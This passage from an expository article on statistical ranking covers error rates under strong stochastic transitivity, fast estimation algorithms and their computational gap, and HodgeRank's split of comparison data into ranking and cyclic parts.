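where $c$ and $C$ are positive constants that do not depend on $n$. For an additive model with a known, suitably smooth $F$ and scores in a bounded range, both bounds are multiples of $1/n$, and maximum likelihood attains the rate. The reason is that each item plays $n-1$ games, which pin down its overall win rate to within about $1/\sqrt n$, and squaring that gives $1/n$.

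Giving up the formula therefore increases the error by at most a factor of order $\log^2 n$, even though the SST class contains tables that no additive model approximates well. This factor is not negligible in practice, since $\log^2 n$ is about 48 for 1,000 items. The theorem gives the scaling of the error but not the constants, and it does not show that an SST estimate will be more accurate than a slightly wrong Bradley–Terry fit on a particular data set.

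The lower bound comes from a family of tables that are hard to estimate even when the order is known. In these tables, every item always beats the items two or more places below it, so only contests between neighbours in the ranking are uncertain. SST allows each of these $n-1$ probabilities to be anything from 1/2 to 1, regardless of the others. The data contain one result for each of these contests. If the higher-ranked item wins, its true probability of winning could easily be 0.6 or 0.9, and the other results don't help to tell which. The best estimate is 1/2 if the higher-ranked item loses and about 0.79 if it wins, with a worst-case expected squared error of about 0.043. Each contest appears twice in the matrix, once from each item's point of view, so the average error over all $n^2$ entries is about $0.086/n$.

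The upper bound comes from least squares, which chooses the SST matrix $\hat P$ closest to the observed zeros and ones. Let $W = Y - P$ be the noise and $D = \hat P - P$ the error of the estimate. The true matrix was also available to choose, so $\hat P$ must be at least as close to $Y$ as $P$ is:

$$\sum (W_{ij}-D_{ij})^2 \le \sum W_{ij}^2, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum D_{ij}^2 \le 2\sum D_{ij}W_{ij}.$$

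The total squared error is at most twice the overlap between the error and the noise. For any table $D$ fixed in advance, the positive and negative terms in the overlap mostly cancel. But the $D$ that results from least squares depends on the noise, so the proof has to bound the largest overlap over every $D$ that could arise. If there were $K$ candidates, all with total squared size $t^2$, the largest overlap would be of order $t\sqrt{\log K}$, and the inequality would then imply that $t^2$ is at most of order $\log K$.

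There are $n!$ possible orders of $n$ items, and $\log n!$ is roughly $n\log n$, far below the $n(n-1)/2$ comparison results available. With 1,000 items, specifying one order takes about 8,500 bits, and there are 499,500 results.

For a given order, infinitely many matrices have entries that rise along the rows and fall down the columns, so the proof uses metric entropy to measure the size of this class. The metric entropy at resolution $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the smallest number of matrices needed to have one within distance $\varepsilon$ of every member of the class, where distance is the square root of the total squared difference. A 2007 result by Fuchang Gao and Jon Wellner bounds this entropy, for a fixed order, by a multiple of $(n^2/\varepsilon^2)\log^2(n/\varepsilon)$. Combining the entropies at all resolutions gives a total squared error of order $n\log^2 n$, and dividing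 by the $n^2$ entries gives the upper bound in the theorem. Unrestricted matrices have a metric entropy of order $n^2$, which is why their average error doesn't fall as $n$ grows.

*Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2025) describes the optimal error as the sum of the error from not knowing the order and the error from estimating a monotone matrix whose order is known. With one result per pair, both are of order $1/n$ up to logarithmic factors. *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations* (Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright, 2018) relates the remaining logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds to a similar gap in what is known about the metric entropy of monotone matrices.

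### The search over orders

For a fixed order, finding the closest matrix is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly. The full SST class is a union of $n!$ convex sets, one for each order, and the union is not convex. For example, each of Condorcet's three rankings gives a matrix in which the higher-ranked item always wins. All three matrices satisfy SST, but their average is a majority cycle. A search that improves the fit in small steps can therefore get stuck at an order that is not the best.

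The running example illustrates the exhaustive search with three items, which have six possible orders. If there are enough results for the observed frequencies to equal the true probabilities, the order A, C, B fits best. It keeps A's 80% chance against B and makes the other two contests even. The errors are 0, 10 and 5 percentage points, compared with 15 on every pair for the Bradley–Terry fit. The order B, C, A fits worst because it must raise B's chance against A from 20% to 50%. No SST matrix can reproduce the cycle, so more data would not remove the remaining error.

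Ten items can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and 20 items in about $2.4\times10^{18}$. Shah and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that no algorithm can find the exact least-squares solution in time polynomial in $n$. Faster estimators avoid searching through all the possible orders.

An accurate SST estimate of the probabilities also gives a usable ranking. Shah and colleagues show that rearranging the true matrix in the estimate's order changes it by at most four times the squared error of the estimate. The ranking may still put some items in the wrong order, but mostly items with similar probabilities of beating the others.

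### Easier tables and larger samples

Some tables can be estimated much more accurately than the general worst-case rate. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *Feeling the Bern*, consider tables in which some items are interchangeable, with the same record against every opponent. If the largest such group has $k$ items, and the estimator knows the sizes of all the groups, the best worst-case error is of order $(n-k+1)/n^2$ up to logarithms. When 990 items out of 1,000 are interchangeable, this is about 90 times smaller than the general rate. Plain least squares does not take advantage of these groups, and in the most favourable cases its error is about $n$ times larger than necessary, again up to logarithms. Adding a reward for large groups of interchangeable items to the least-squares criterion fixes this in theory, but the new criterion is also hard to optimise.

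The near-equality with additive models also depends on having few results per pair. Let $N$ be the total number of comparisons. According to Mao and colleagues, the minimax rate under SST, ignoring logarithms, is

| Number of comparisons $N$ | Best worst-case error |
|---|---|
| from $n$ to $n^2$ | $n/N$ |
| from $n^2$ to $n^4$ | $1/\sqrt{N}$ |
| above $n^4$ | $n^2/N$ |

In the first row, most of the error comes from not knowing the order. In the second, the many possible shapes of a monotone matrix contribute more error than the unknown order. In the third, using each pair's observed win frequency does as well as any other method in the worst case. The error of a correct additive model falls like $n/N$ in all three rows, because the model only has to estimate $n-1$ scores. If every pair meets 100 times instead of once, the additive error shrinks by a factor of about 100, but the SST error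 shrinks by a factor of only about 10. SST protects against a wrong additive model, but its error relative to that of a correct one is larger when there is plenty of data per pair.

### When only some pairs meet

With thousands of items, most pairs are never compared. Suppose that each pair is compared once with probability $p$, independently of the others. Shah and colleagues enter 1/2 for the missing results and multiply every observed result's distance from 1/2 by $1/p$. If $p = 0.1$, a win counts as 5.5 and a loss as −4.5. These values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but each entry equals the true probability on average. Least squares then gives an error of at most $C\log^2 n/(np)$, and no method can achieve an error below $c/(np)$, if $p$ is at least a constant divided by $n$.

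The product $np$, roughly the number of opponents each item meets, determines the rate. Ten thousand items that each meet about 1,000 opponents give the same error, up to logarithmic factors, as 1,000 items that all meet one another. Chatterjee and Mukherjee note that the error does not go to zero if $np$ stays bounded as the number of items grows.

This result relies on choosing the pairs at random. Pananjady and colleagues show that estimation can fail with a fixed schedule. Suppose the items form two teams of equal size, and each item meets everyone on the other team but nobody on its own. If every member of one team is better than every member of the other, and the better item always wins, the results contain no information about the order within either team. The worst-case error is at least about 1/16, however many times each scheduled pair meets. For an additive model whose scores lie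 in a bounded range, the same schedule is enough, because matches against common opponents place all the scores on one scale. Under such a model, unlimited data on any connected schedule would determine every probability.

Randomly assigning items to places in the schedule restores consistent estimation under SST for many common schedules. It mixes strong and weak items across the two teams, so an item's share of wins is informative about its place in the whole order. An experimenter can usually arrange this, but a sports league with fixed divisions may not be able to.

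### Why the weaker conditions are not enough

SST is a demanding assumption, but Shah and colleagues prove that neither MST nor WST can replace it in the theorem. With one result per pair, the worst-case error of any estimator over all MST matrices stays above a positive constant, however many items there are. The same is true for WST, because every MST matrix also satisfies WST.

A simple construction shows why. Put half the items in a top group and half in a bottom group, and make every contest within a group even. Let each top item beat each bottom item with any probability above 1/2, chosen separately for every pair. If A and B are in the top group and C is in the bottom group, MST requires

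$$P_{AC} \ge \min(P_{AB}, P_{BC}) = \min(1/2, P_{BC}) = 1/2,$$

which already holds. The other chains work in the same way, because every chain that MST restricts includes an even contest. (Shah and colleagues alternate the two kinds of item down the ranking instead, and the resulting ties break the definition by triples. Keeping the groups apart avoids this.)

About half of all pairs can therefore each have any probability between 1/2 and 1, regardless of the others, even when each item's group is known. As in the lower-bound proof, each of these probabilities must be estimated from one result, with a worst-case squared error of about 0.043. Only $n-1$ pairs were free in that proof, so their share of the table shrank as $n$ grew. Here the share stays at about one half, so the average squared error is at least 0.021, or about 15 percentage points per entry.

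SST would rule out most of these tables because it requires $P_{AC}$ to be at least as large as $P_{BC}$ whenever A ranks above B, so results against the same opponent inform one another. MST only requires $P_{AC}$ to be at least the smaller of $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$ when A ranks above B and B above C. If either of those contests is even, this bound falls to 1/2 and the connection disappears. For the worst MST tables, results against new opponents cannot replace repeated contests between the same pair. Even without a transitivity assumption, if each pair meets $k$ times, the observed win frequencies have an average squared error of at most $1/(4k)$.

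## Fast algorithms for strongly transitive data and their remaining gap

Least squares over all SST matrices attains the minimax rate of about $1/n$, but no known algorithm computes it in reasonable time for thousands of items. A practical method must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A statistical-computational gap exists when the best polynomial-time method needs more data or makes larger errors than the best method of any kind.

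The standard example is a hidden clique. In a network of 10,000 people, each pair is linked with probability 1/2, and then everyone in a secretly chosen group is linked to everyone else in it. An exhaustive search can find the group once it has a few dozen members, but the known fast methods need it to have about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, calls the sizes in between "possible-but-hard".

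Successive fast methods for SST have achieved rates closer to $1/n$. The rates below omit logarithmic factors and, unless stated otherwise, assume about one result per pair.

### Thresholding and win totals

Singular value thresholding subtracts 1/2 from every result, then writes the table as a sum of $n$ patterns. Within each pattern, all the rows are multiples of a single row. Each pattern's strength is called its singular value. Coin-flip noise alone produces singular values up to about $\sqrt n$, so the method discards every pattern with a singular value below that and adds up the rest.

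This works because a few patterns capture most of any SST table. According to Mao and colleagues, Sourav Chatterjee's original analysis gave an error bound of $n^{-1/4}$, which Shah and colleagues improved to $n^{-1/2}$. The method does no better on the noisy sorting table, in which the higher-ranked item always wins with the same probability, because the entries jump at the diagonal and reproducing a jump takes many patterns. The strength of the $k$-th pattern falls off roughly like $n/k$, so only about $\sqrt n$ patterns are stronger than the noise. The discarded patterns contain about $1/\sqrt n$ of the table's total squared size.

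A second method sorts the items by their number of wins and then fits the closest matrix that is monotone in that order, a step called isotonic regression. In the running example, the win totals give the order A, C, B, the same order that the exhaustive search selected. Sorting takes almost no time, but the worst-case error is again $n^{-1/2}$.

The error comes from noise in the totals. Chance moves an item's number of wins by about $\sqrt n$, so sorting by wins can reverse two items whose expected totals differ by that much. Under SST, the better item does at least as well against every opponent, so the differences between the two items' win probabilities all have the same sign and add up to about $\sqrt n$. Each difference is at most 1, so the sum of their squares is no larger. Averaged over $n$ opponents, the squared error is about $n^{-1/2}$.

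Suppose there are 10,000 items, and A and B each win about half the time against 9,900 of them. Against the 100 weakest, A always wins and B wins half the time. A's expected total is 50 wins higher, but the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of about 70, so B finishes ahead about 24% of the time. The 9,900 other results only add noise, and the results against the 100 weakest would be enough to rank A above B, since A wins all 100 and B wins about 50, give or take 5.

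### When every pair has a clear favourite

Shah and colleagues reach the optimal rate in polynomial time when the better item wins each contest with probability at least $1/2 + \gamma$, for a fixed $\gamma > 0$. Their method first finds the order that the fewest results contradict, then fits the closest SST matrix with that order.

Finding such an order is intractable in general. But when comparisons have clear favourites, Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel showed in 2008 that the best order puts every item within about $\log n$ places of its true position, so a search over local rearrangements is enough. Small displacements have little effect on the estimated probabilities. Each column of the ordered matrix falls from at most 1 to at least 0, so if no item is more than $m$ places out, the changes in a column add up to a small multiple of $m$. The average squared error from misplacement is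 then of order $m/n$.

Mao and colleagues note that the running time of Braverman and Mossel's algorithm is a large, unspecified power of $n$. The greater limitation is the assumption that no pair is almost even. If thousands of items have Bradley–Terry scores in a bounded range, many pairs must be almost even, so the guarantee does not apply.

### Sorting in two dimensions

The two-dimensional sorting algorithm of Mao and colleagues looks for informative groups of opponents, like the 100 weakest in the example above. It has five steps:

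1. Split the data into two independent halves.
2. Sort the opponents by their totals in the first half, and divide them into blocks with similar totals. Merge small blocks until each contains at least about $\sqrt n$ opponents.
3. In the second half, compare every two items on their overall totals and on their totals within each block. If any difference is too large to be chance, draw an arrow from the weaker item to the stronger one.
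4. Choose an order that agrees with all the arrows.
5. Fit the closest monotone matrix with that order.

The gain is easiest to see when the order of the opponents is known and every block contains $\sqrt n$ of them. If there is no arrow between two items, their overall totals differ by at most about $\sqrt n$, and their totals within a block differ by at most about $n^{1/4}$. The sum of the squared gaps in a block is at most the largest gap times the sum of the gaps, which is at most about $n^{1/4}$ times the largest gap.

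The largest gaps, summed over all the blocks, total at most 3. The average gaps add up to at most $\sqrt n/\sqrt n = 1$. The largest gap in a block can exceed the average only if one of the two rows changes within the block, and each row rises by at most 1 from end to end, so the excesses add up to at most 2. The squared gaps therefore total at most about $3n^{1/4}$, and dividing by $n$ gives a bound of order $n^{-3/4}$.

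When the first sort has to estimate the order of the opponents, some items can still be badly misplaced. Mao and colleagues prove that, under any ranking method, the error in the worst row can be of order $n^{-1/2}$. Earlier analyses bounded the average error by the worst row's error, so they could not show a rate better than $n^{-1/2}$. Averaging over all rows brings the bound back to $n^{-3/4}$.

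The method is also the first fast one to match the minimax rate over any range of sample sizes. It does so once there are about $n^3$ comparisons in total, or $n$ per pair, provided that it switches to the raw win frequencies above $n^5$. With fewer comparisons, its error is larger than the minimax rate. Mao and colleagues show that a better analysis could not remove this gap, because the algorithm's error on noisy sorting tables is of the same order as their upper bound. Repeating the procedure on its own output fixes the problem for noisy sorting but not for SST in general. Their proof also needs two independent results per pair, because the blocks must not depend on the results used to compare the items.

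### Using the rest of the table

Once two-dimensional sorting has fixed the blocks, it decides between two items using only the difference between their rows. Liu and Moitra (2020), in *Better Algorithms for Estimating Non-Parametric Models in Crowd-Sourcing and Rank Aggregation*, identify $n^{-3/4}$ as the natural barrier for methods of this kind. Two rows may differ on a set of opponents that is too hard to identify from those rows alone. If hundreds of other items differ in the same way, an algorithm can find the set by using the whole table.

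Liu and Moitra use this shared information to split items into progressively finer groups by hierarchical clustering. They also pool results from the parts of the table where the probabilities change most. Their method runs in nearly linear time and has an error of $n^{-5/6+o(1)}$, where the $o(1)$ term vanishes as $n$ grows. It needs several results per pair, but this number can grow more slowly than any power of $n$.

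Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen (2023), in *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time*, reach $n^{-5/6}$ without the correction and with an average of one result per pair. Their method, iterative soft ranking, builds a graph in which each arrow's weight measures the strength of the evidence that one item ranks above another, and increases these weights over repeated rounds.

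Each round takes a group of items that the graph has not yet separated, along with some items that clearly rank above the group and some that clearly rank below it. Against any opponent, each item in the group must have a winning probability between those of the higher and lower items. If these bounds nearly coincide, the opponent cannot help separate the group, so the method drops it. A spectral step then finds the main pattern of variation in the group's results against the remaining opponents. This pattern determines how much weight each opponent gets when the method compares the items again. After the last round, the method outputs an order that agrees with the graph as well as possible.

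In the example with the 100 weakest opponents, items clearly above the group and items clearly below it would have similar records against most of the other 9,900 opponents. Dropping those opponents would remove most of the noise that hides A's advantage.

Iterative soft ranking does not use the order of the opponents. Pilliat and colleagues designed it for the isotonic model, in which $n$ experts answer $d$ questions. The experts can be ranked so that a better expert is at least as likely as a worse one to answer any question correctly, but which of two questions is harder may depend on the expert. Every SST matrix fits this model if we treat the opponents as the questions.

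In the isotonic model with as many questions as experts, the best possible error for the ranking is $n^{-5/6}$, whatever the running time. The lower bound comes from tables such as one with a million experts in 100 tiers of 10,000. In each tier, half the experts have an advantage of half a percentage point on 100,000 of the million questions, and each tier has a different set of these questions. A favoured expert then answers about 500 more questions correctly, which is no more than the chance variation in an expert's total. On any one of those questions, the favoured half of a tier gains only 25 correct answers, while chance moves the tier's total by about 50. Under SST, the opponents must follow the same order as the items, so each tier cannot have an arbitrary set. An algorithm for SST data has to use that restriction to do better than $n^{-5/6}$.

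### The rates on one scale

Carpentier and Verzelen report the total squared error over the table, for example $n^{7/6}$ for iterative soft ranking. Dividing by the $n^2$ entries puts all the methods on the scale used here. The last two columns give each rate at $n = 10{,}000$. They leave out constants and logarithms, so they are not predictions of the actual error.

| Method | Average squared error | For $n = 10{,}000$ | Typical error per entry |
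|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value thresholding | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.01 | 10 points |
| Win totals and isotonic regression | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.01 | 10 points |
| Two-dimensional sorting | $n^{-3/4}$ | 0.001 | 3.2 points |
| Hierarchical clustering | $n^{-5/6}$ | 0.00046 | 2.2 points |
| Iterative soft ranking | $n^{-5/6}$ | 0.00046 | 2.2 points |
| Two-stage method (clear favourites only) | $1/n$ | 0.0001 | 1 point |
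| Least squares over all orders (no fast algorithm known) | $1/n$ | 0.0001 | 1 point |

For 10,000 items, the rates $n^{-3/4}$ and $n^{-5/6}$ differ by a factor of only 2.2, while $\log n$ is about 9. We therefore cannot tell from the table which of these methods would be more accurate on a real data set of this size.

When only a random fraction $p$ of the pairs is compared, $np$, roughly the number of opponents per item, replaces $n$ in the optimal rate and in the rates for win totals, two-dimensional sorting and iterative soft ranking. Ignoring constants again, matching the optimal error at 10,000 opponents per item would take about 63,000 opponents per item with iterative soft ranking, 215,000 with two-dimensional sorting and 100 million with win totals.

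### Whether the gap is real

The remaining gap for SST is between $n^{-5/6}$ and $1/n$. In their December 2025 survey, Carpentier and Verzelen describe the rate for SST as still suboptimal. They call it an important open problem whether an efficient algorithm can reach the optimum in the closely related bi-isotonic model, where experts and questions each have their own unknown order.

Iterative soft ranking attains the optimal rate in the isotonic model, where many researchers had expected a gap. It does so for the ranking and, when followed by isotonic regression, for the probabilities. The gap also disappears when the order of the questions is known and only the experts need sorting, a case in which Liu and Moitra reach $n^{-1+o(1)}$. The difficulty in the bi-isotonic model therefore comes from having to find two orders at once. In SST the two orders are the same, but no one has found a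 way to use this to reach $1/n$.

In *Feeling the Bern*, Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright proved that if hidden cliques are as hard to find as they seem, no fast method can take full advantage of large groups of interchangeable items. The theorem concerns how well a method adapts to unusually easy tables, but partly because of it, several researchers conjectured a gap for the ordinary worst-case error too. The best fast worst-case rate was then $n^{-1/2}$, and it has improved twice since.

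Low-degree polynomials provide a more general way to look for evidence of a gap. This approach considers only estimators that are polynomials of degree at most $D$ in the observed results. An item's win total has degree 1, and a count of the opponents against whom two items had the same result has degree 2. The approach assumes that for many problems, polynomials of degree about $\log n$ do as well as any polynomial-time algorithm, as Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2025) state in *Computational barriers for permutation-based problems, and cumulants of weakly dependent random variables*. A proof that all such polynomials fail where an exhaustive search would succeed is therefore evidence of a gap.

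Low-degree polynomials provably fail, but the inference that all fast algorithms fail too is a conjecture. That inference is wrong for some problems, such as certain noise-free systems of equations that Gaussian elimination solves quickly but low-degree polynomials cannot solve. Even and colleagues add that their bounds determine the hard range only up to logarithmic factors.

A low-degree bound also applies only to the task for which it was proved. Carpentier and Verzelen show this with a hidden block, in which some experts have an advantage on some of the questions and everyone otherwise guesses. For some block sizes, low-degree polynomials cannot identify the better experts, although an exhaustive search could. But these blocks add too little error to create a gap in the worst-case ranking error over all block sizes. With $n$ experts, $n$ questions and the largest possible advantage, a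 block that fast methods miss has fewer than about $\sqrt n$ rows and $\sqrt n$ columns. It therefore covers at most about $n$ of the $n^2$ entries and adds at most about $1/n$ to the average error, which is no more than the optimal rate.

The same contrast appears in the isotonic model as a whole. Low-degree bounds suggest a gap for detecting whether the experts differ from random guessers, but there is no gap for ranking them.

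Stronger evidence of a gap exists for seriation, the problem of ordering items from noisy measurements of how close together they are, as when archaeologists date graves by the similarity of their contents. In the version that Even and colleagues study, the measured similarity of two items is $\lambda$ if they are within $\rho$ places of each other and zero otherwise, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 items and $\rho = 1{,}000$, and ignoring logarithmic factors, recovering the pattern is statistically possible when $\lambda$ is about 0.03, but low-degree polynomials and the known fast algorithms require about 0.1.

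Seriation shows that an unknown order can create a gap, but its row totals give almost no information about the order, because all items except those near the two ends have the same expected total similarity. Under SST, by contrast, the totals provide a rough first ranking, which two-dimensional sorting then refines. Carpentier and Verzelen's survey reports no low-degree bound that separates $n^{-5/6}$ from $1/n$ for SST. Such a bound would require a family of SST tables on which every low-degree estimator has an average error well above $1/n$.

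## Splitting comparison data into a ranking part and a cyclic part

HodgeRank splits any table of comparisons into the score differences that fit it most closely and a remainder that consists entirely of cycles. Unlike SST, it does not assume that the items have a common order. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method, and the 2010 journal version named it after Hodge theory, the branch of geometry it draws on.

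### Comparisons as flows on a network

We can draw each item as a point, with an edge between two points if anyone has compared those items. Each edge carries a number, such as the log-odds $M_{ij}$, which changes sign when the edge's direction is reversed. Jiang and colleagues call these numbers together an edge flow. An edge flow holds the same information as a skew-symmetric table with blank entries for the pairs nobody has compared.

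Any set of scores produces a flow, $s_i - s_j$, called a gradient flow. Its values sum to zero around any loop, just as climbs and descents cancel on a walk that returns to its start. In other flows, this sum can be nonzero. The sum around a triangle, $M_{ij} + M_{jk} + M_{ki}$, is called the triangle's curl.

Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, prove that the log-odds sum to zero around every loop exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. They compare a non-zero sum to arbitrage in a currency market, where a trader makes money by exchanging currencies in a circle.

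HodgeRank chooses the scores by least squares:

$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{\text{compared pairs}} w_{ij}\,\bigl(M_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)\bigr)^2,$$

where the weight $w_{ij}$ is usually the number of times $i$ and $j$ have met. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one equation per item,

$$\sum_j w_{ij}(s_i - s_j) = \sum_j w_{ij}M_{ij}.$$

In other words, each item's fitted log-odds must have the same weighted total as its observed log-odds. In matrix form the equations are $Ls = d$, where $d_i$ is the total on the right and $L$ is the graph Laplacian. The diagonal entry $L_{ii}$ is the sum of item $i$'s weights, and the entry for a pair is $-w_{ij}$. If the network is connected, the scores are unique once we centre them on zero, and $s = L^{+}d$, where $L^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $L$. If every pair has met equally often, the solution is just a row average:

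$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j M_{ij}.$$

The remainder, $C_{ij} = M_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)$, is the cyclic part. By the equations above, its weighted total is zero at every item, so whatever flows into an item also flows out. It follows that the two parts are orthogonal:

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}(s_i - s_j)\,C_{ij} = \sum_i s_i \sum_j w_{ij}C_{ij} = 0.$$

The squared sizes of the two parts therefore add up to the squared size of the data, so we can calculate what share of the data is cyclic.

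### The running example

The log-odds in the running example sum to 1.99 around the cycle. With equal weights, least squares spreads this total evenly over the three edges, 0.66 on each. The row averages give the scores $s_A = 0.33$, $s_C = 0.07$ and $s_B = -0.40$.

| Comparison | Log-odds M | Score difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| B over C | 0.20 | −0.46 | 0.66 |
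| C over A | 0.41 | −0.26 | 0.66 |

The squared log-odds add up to 2.13, of which the cyclic part contributes 1.32, or 62%. The scores differ slightly from the Bradley–Terry fit in the first section (0.27, 0.07 and −0.34) because maximum likelihood matches each item's total wins, while least squares matches its total log-odds.

To see which parts of a ranking to distrust, Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic flow of a triangle by the score difference on one of its edges. In this example, the absolute ratio is 0.92 for A and B, 1.43 for B and C, and 2.57 for A and C. It exceeds 1 in the two pairs where the item with the higher score is the less favoured one in the direct comparison.

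Other methods can produce a different ranking from the same table. Kemeny's rule picks the order with the fewest disagreements with individual votes. Here that order is C, A, B, because it contradicts only the narrow majority for B over C. Finding Kemeny's order is intractable in general, whereas computing HodgeRank's scores takes about $n^3$ arithmetic operations.

The split also depends on the weights. With the same probabilities, if A and B had met ten times as often as each of the other two pairs, the cyclic part would be 0.09 on their edge and 0.95 on each of the others.

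### Triangles and longer loops

When some pairs have never met, a cycle may contain no triangles. Take Efron's four dice from the first section, and suppose we have rolled only A against B, B against C, C against D, and D against A. Each die beats the next with probability 2/3, which is a log-odds of 0.69, and loses to the one before it by the same amount. Each die's log-odds therefore sum to zero, and all four scores are zero. The whole flow is cyclic, with a sum of 2.77 around the loop, but there is no curl because the network has no triangles.

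A flow like this is harmonic, meaning it has zero curl on every triangle and a zero total at every item. In general, the cyclic part splits into two orthogonal pieces, a curl flow that combines flows around triangles and a harmonic flow that circulates only around longer loops that triangles do not fill.

Suppose we also roll A against C, and C wins 5/9 of the time. The new edge splits the loop into two triangles. The curl is 1.61 around A, B, C and 1.16 around A, C, D, and these add up to 2.77 because the triangles cross the new edge in opposite directions. The harmonic part is now zero, although the dice are the same, so whether a cycle counts as harmonic depends on which pairs have been compared.

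If every pair has been compared, triangles fill every loop and there is no harmonic part. Sparse ratings can still give a nearly complete network. In Netflix's prediction contest data, 99% of possible ratings are missing, but only 0.22% of film pairs have no viewer who rated both. Jiang and colleagues also cite a theorem by Matthew Kahle on random networks, which implies that a harmonic part is likely only at intermediate densities, because very sparse networks have no loops and triangles fill the loops in dense ones.

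Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large curl part with a small harmonic part means that a ranking is reliable for items far apart but not for close neighbours. Their example is gourmets who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who all prefer the second group. The data may follow this pattern, but the split cannot establish that, because "local" refers to short loops in the network, and a triangle can join the first, fiftieth and last items in a ranking. When every pair has been compared, the harmonic part is zero even if the last item regularly beats the first.

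### A cyclic part without a majority cycle

Any table with a majority cycle has a non-zero cyclic part, because score differences alone would put the items in order. The converse is false. Take the noisy sorting model, which satisfies SST, with A ranked above B, B above C, and a probability of 0.9 that the higher-ranked item wins. Each log-odds is $\log 9 = 2.20$, but scores that fit A against B and B against C would predict 4.39 for A against C. The sum around the triangle is

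$$2.20 + 2.20 - 2.20 = 2.20,$$

so the cyclic part is 0.73 on each edge. Its share of the squared log-odds is $(1/3)^2$, or one ninth.

That share would be the same if 0.9 were replaced by any other probability above one half. For $n$ items the share is $(n-2)/(3n)$, which is 27% for ten items and approaches one third as $n$ grows.

Jiang and colleagues quote a formula by Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith for the number of triangles that form majority cycles. Combining it with the split shows how such triangles add to the cyclic part when all favourites are equally strong. If every log-odds is $+1$ or $-1$, the squared size of the cyclic part is

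$$\frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{6} + \frac{8}{n}\times(\text{number of cyclic triangles}).$$

The first term is there even if the items are in perfect order.

For three items, the cyclic share is always above one third when there is a majority cycle and always below one third when MST holds. WST only guarantees that it is below two thirds. For example, if A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 51% of the time, there is no majority cycle, yet 65% of the squared log-odds is cyclic. This share is larger than in the running example, which does have a majority cycle.

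Jiang and colleagues distinguish inconsistency, where the numbers around a loop do not sum to zero, from intransitivity, which depends only on who beats whom. The cyclic part measures inconsistency, but it can mislead as a measure of intransitivity because it also includes every departure from the additive formula on the chosen scale.

### Probabilities or log-odds

The split works for any skew-symmetric table, so users have to choose how to measure one competitor's advantage over another. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) lists expected winnings, the probability of winning minus one half, and log-odds as possible measures, and leaves users to pick one that suits their application.

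On the margin scale, the cyclic part of the running example is 0.15 on each edge and makes up 66% of the squared size instead of 62%. Removing it is the same as reversing 15 wins in 100 around the cycle, as in the first section. With complete data, subtracting a constant from the Borda scores and dividing by $n$ gives the scores on this scale. HodgeRank therefore extends the Borda count to data with missing comparisons.

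A table can be free of cycles on one scale and not on the other:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Cyclic share, log-odds | Cyclic share, margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | 0 | 6% |
| 70% | 70% | 90% | 1% | 0 |

The first row satisfies Bradley–Terry, and the second has additive margins.

The choice of scale can also change the ranking. Suppose B beats A 60% of the time and C 85% of the time, while A beats C 99% of the time. On margins, B comes first, with a row total of 0.45 against A's 0.39. On log-odds, A comes first, 4.19 to 2.14, because log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. If A had won every recorded game against C, the observed log-odds would be infinite and the method could not run without an adjustment.

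The argument for using log-odds is that both parts can then be interpreted in terms of results. Strang and colleagues call a tournament with no cyclic part arbitrage-free, because any loop of wins is as probable as the same loop in reverse. In a favourite-free tournament, which has no ranking part, each item is as likely to beat all its opponents in succession as to lose to all of them. They also show that six sets of assumptions lead to the same split. But the two parts are orthogonal only on the scale where we make the split, as *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* points out for its own model. After conversion to probabilities, their shares no longer add up to the total.

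### Cyclic parts that come from noise

Observed frequencies differ from true probabilities by chance, and most of that noise ends up in the cyclic part. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs. The scores account for 99 dimensions of the table, and the cyclic part has the other 4,851. If all the items are equally good, the noise falls evenly across these dimensions, so on average 98% of the sum of squared margins is cyclic. More comparisons per pair don't change that share, because both parts are pure noise here and shrink at the same rate.

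Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, give the corresponding result for measured comparisons, such as goal differences. If each pair meets $m$ times and a single result has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared residual approaches the average square of the true cyclic part plus $\sigma^2/m$ as the number of items grows. Jiang and colleagues offered the residual as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking but, as Singh and Davidov note, gave no formal procedure for using it. Significance tests provide one by comparing the residual with what noise alone would produce.

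In the running example, if each pair meets 100 times, the standard error of the sum around the cycle is roughly 0.38, so the value of 1.99 is about five standard errors from zero. With ten meetings per pair, the standard error is about 1.2, and a sum that large could plausibly be due to chance.

Even without noise, the cyclic share tends to be larger when there are more items. Strang and colleagues suppose that each competitor's traits are an independent draw from the same distribution and that the traits determine the log-odds. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between A's log-odds against B and A's log-odds against C. If every pair can meet, the expected squared size of the cyclic part is a fraction

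$$(1-2\rho)\,\frac{n-2}{n}$$

of the expected total. Under Bradley–Terry $\rho$ is 1/2, and the cyclic part is zero. If A's result against one opponent carries no information about its result against another, $\rho$ is zero and nearly everything is cyclic in a large tournament. Comparing the cyclic shares of two tournaments of different sizes can therefore be misleading. Strang and colleagues also warn that filling in missing results by random sampling overstates intransitivity.

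### Films, currencies and university websites

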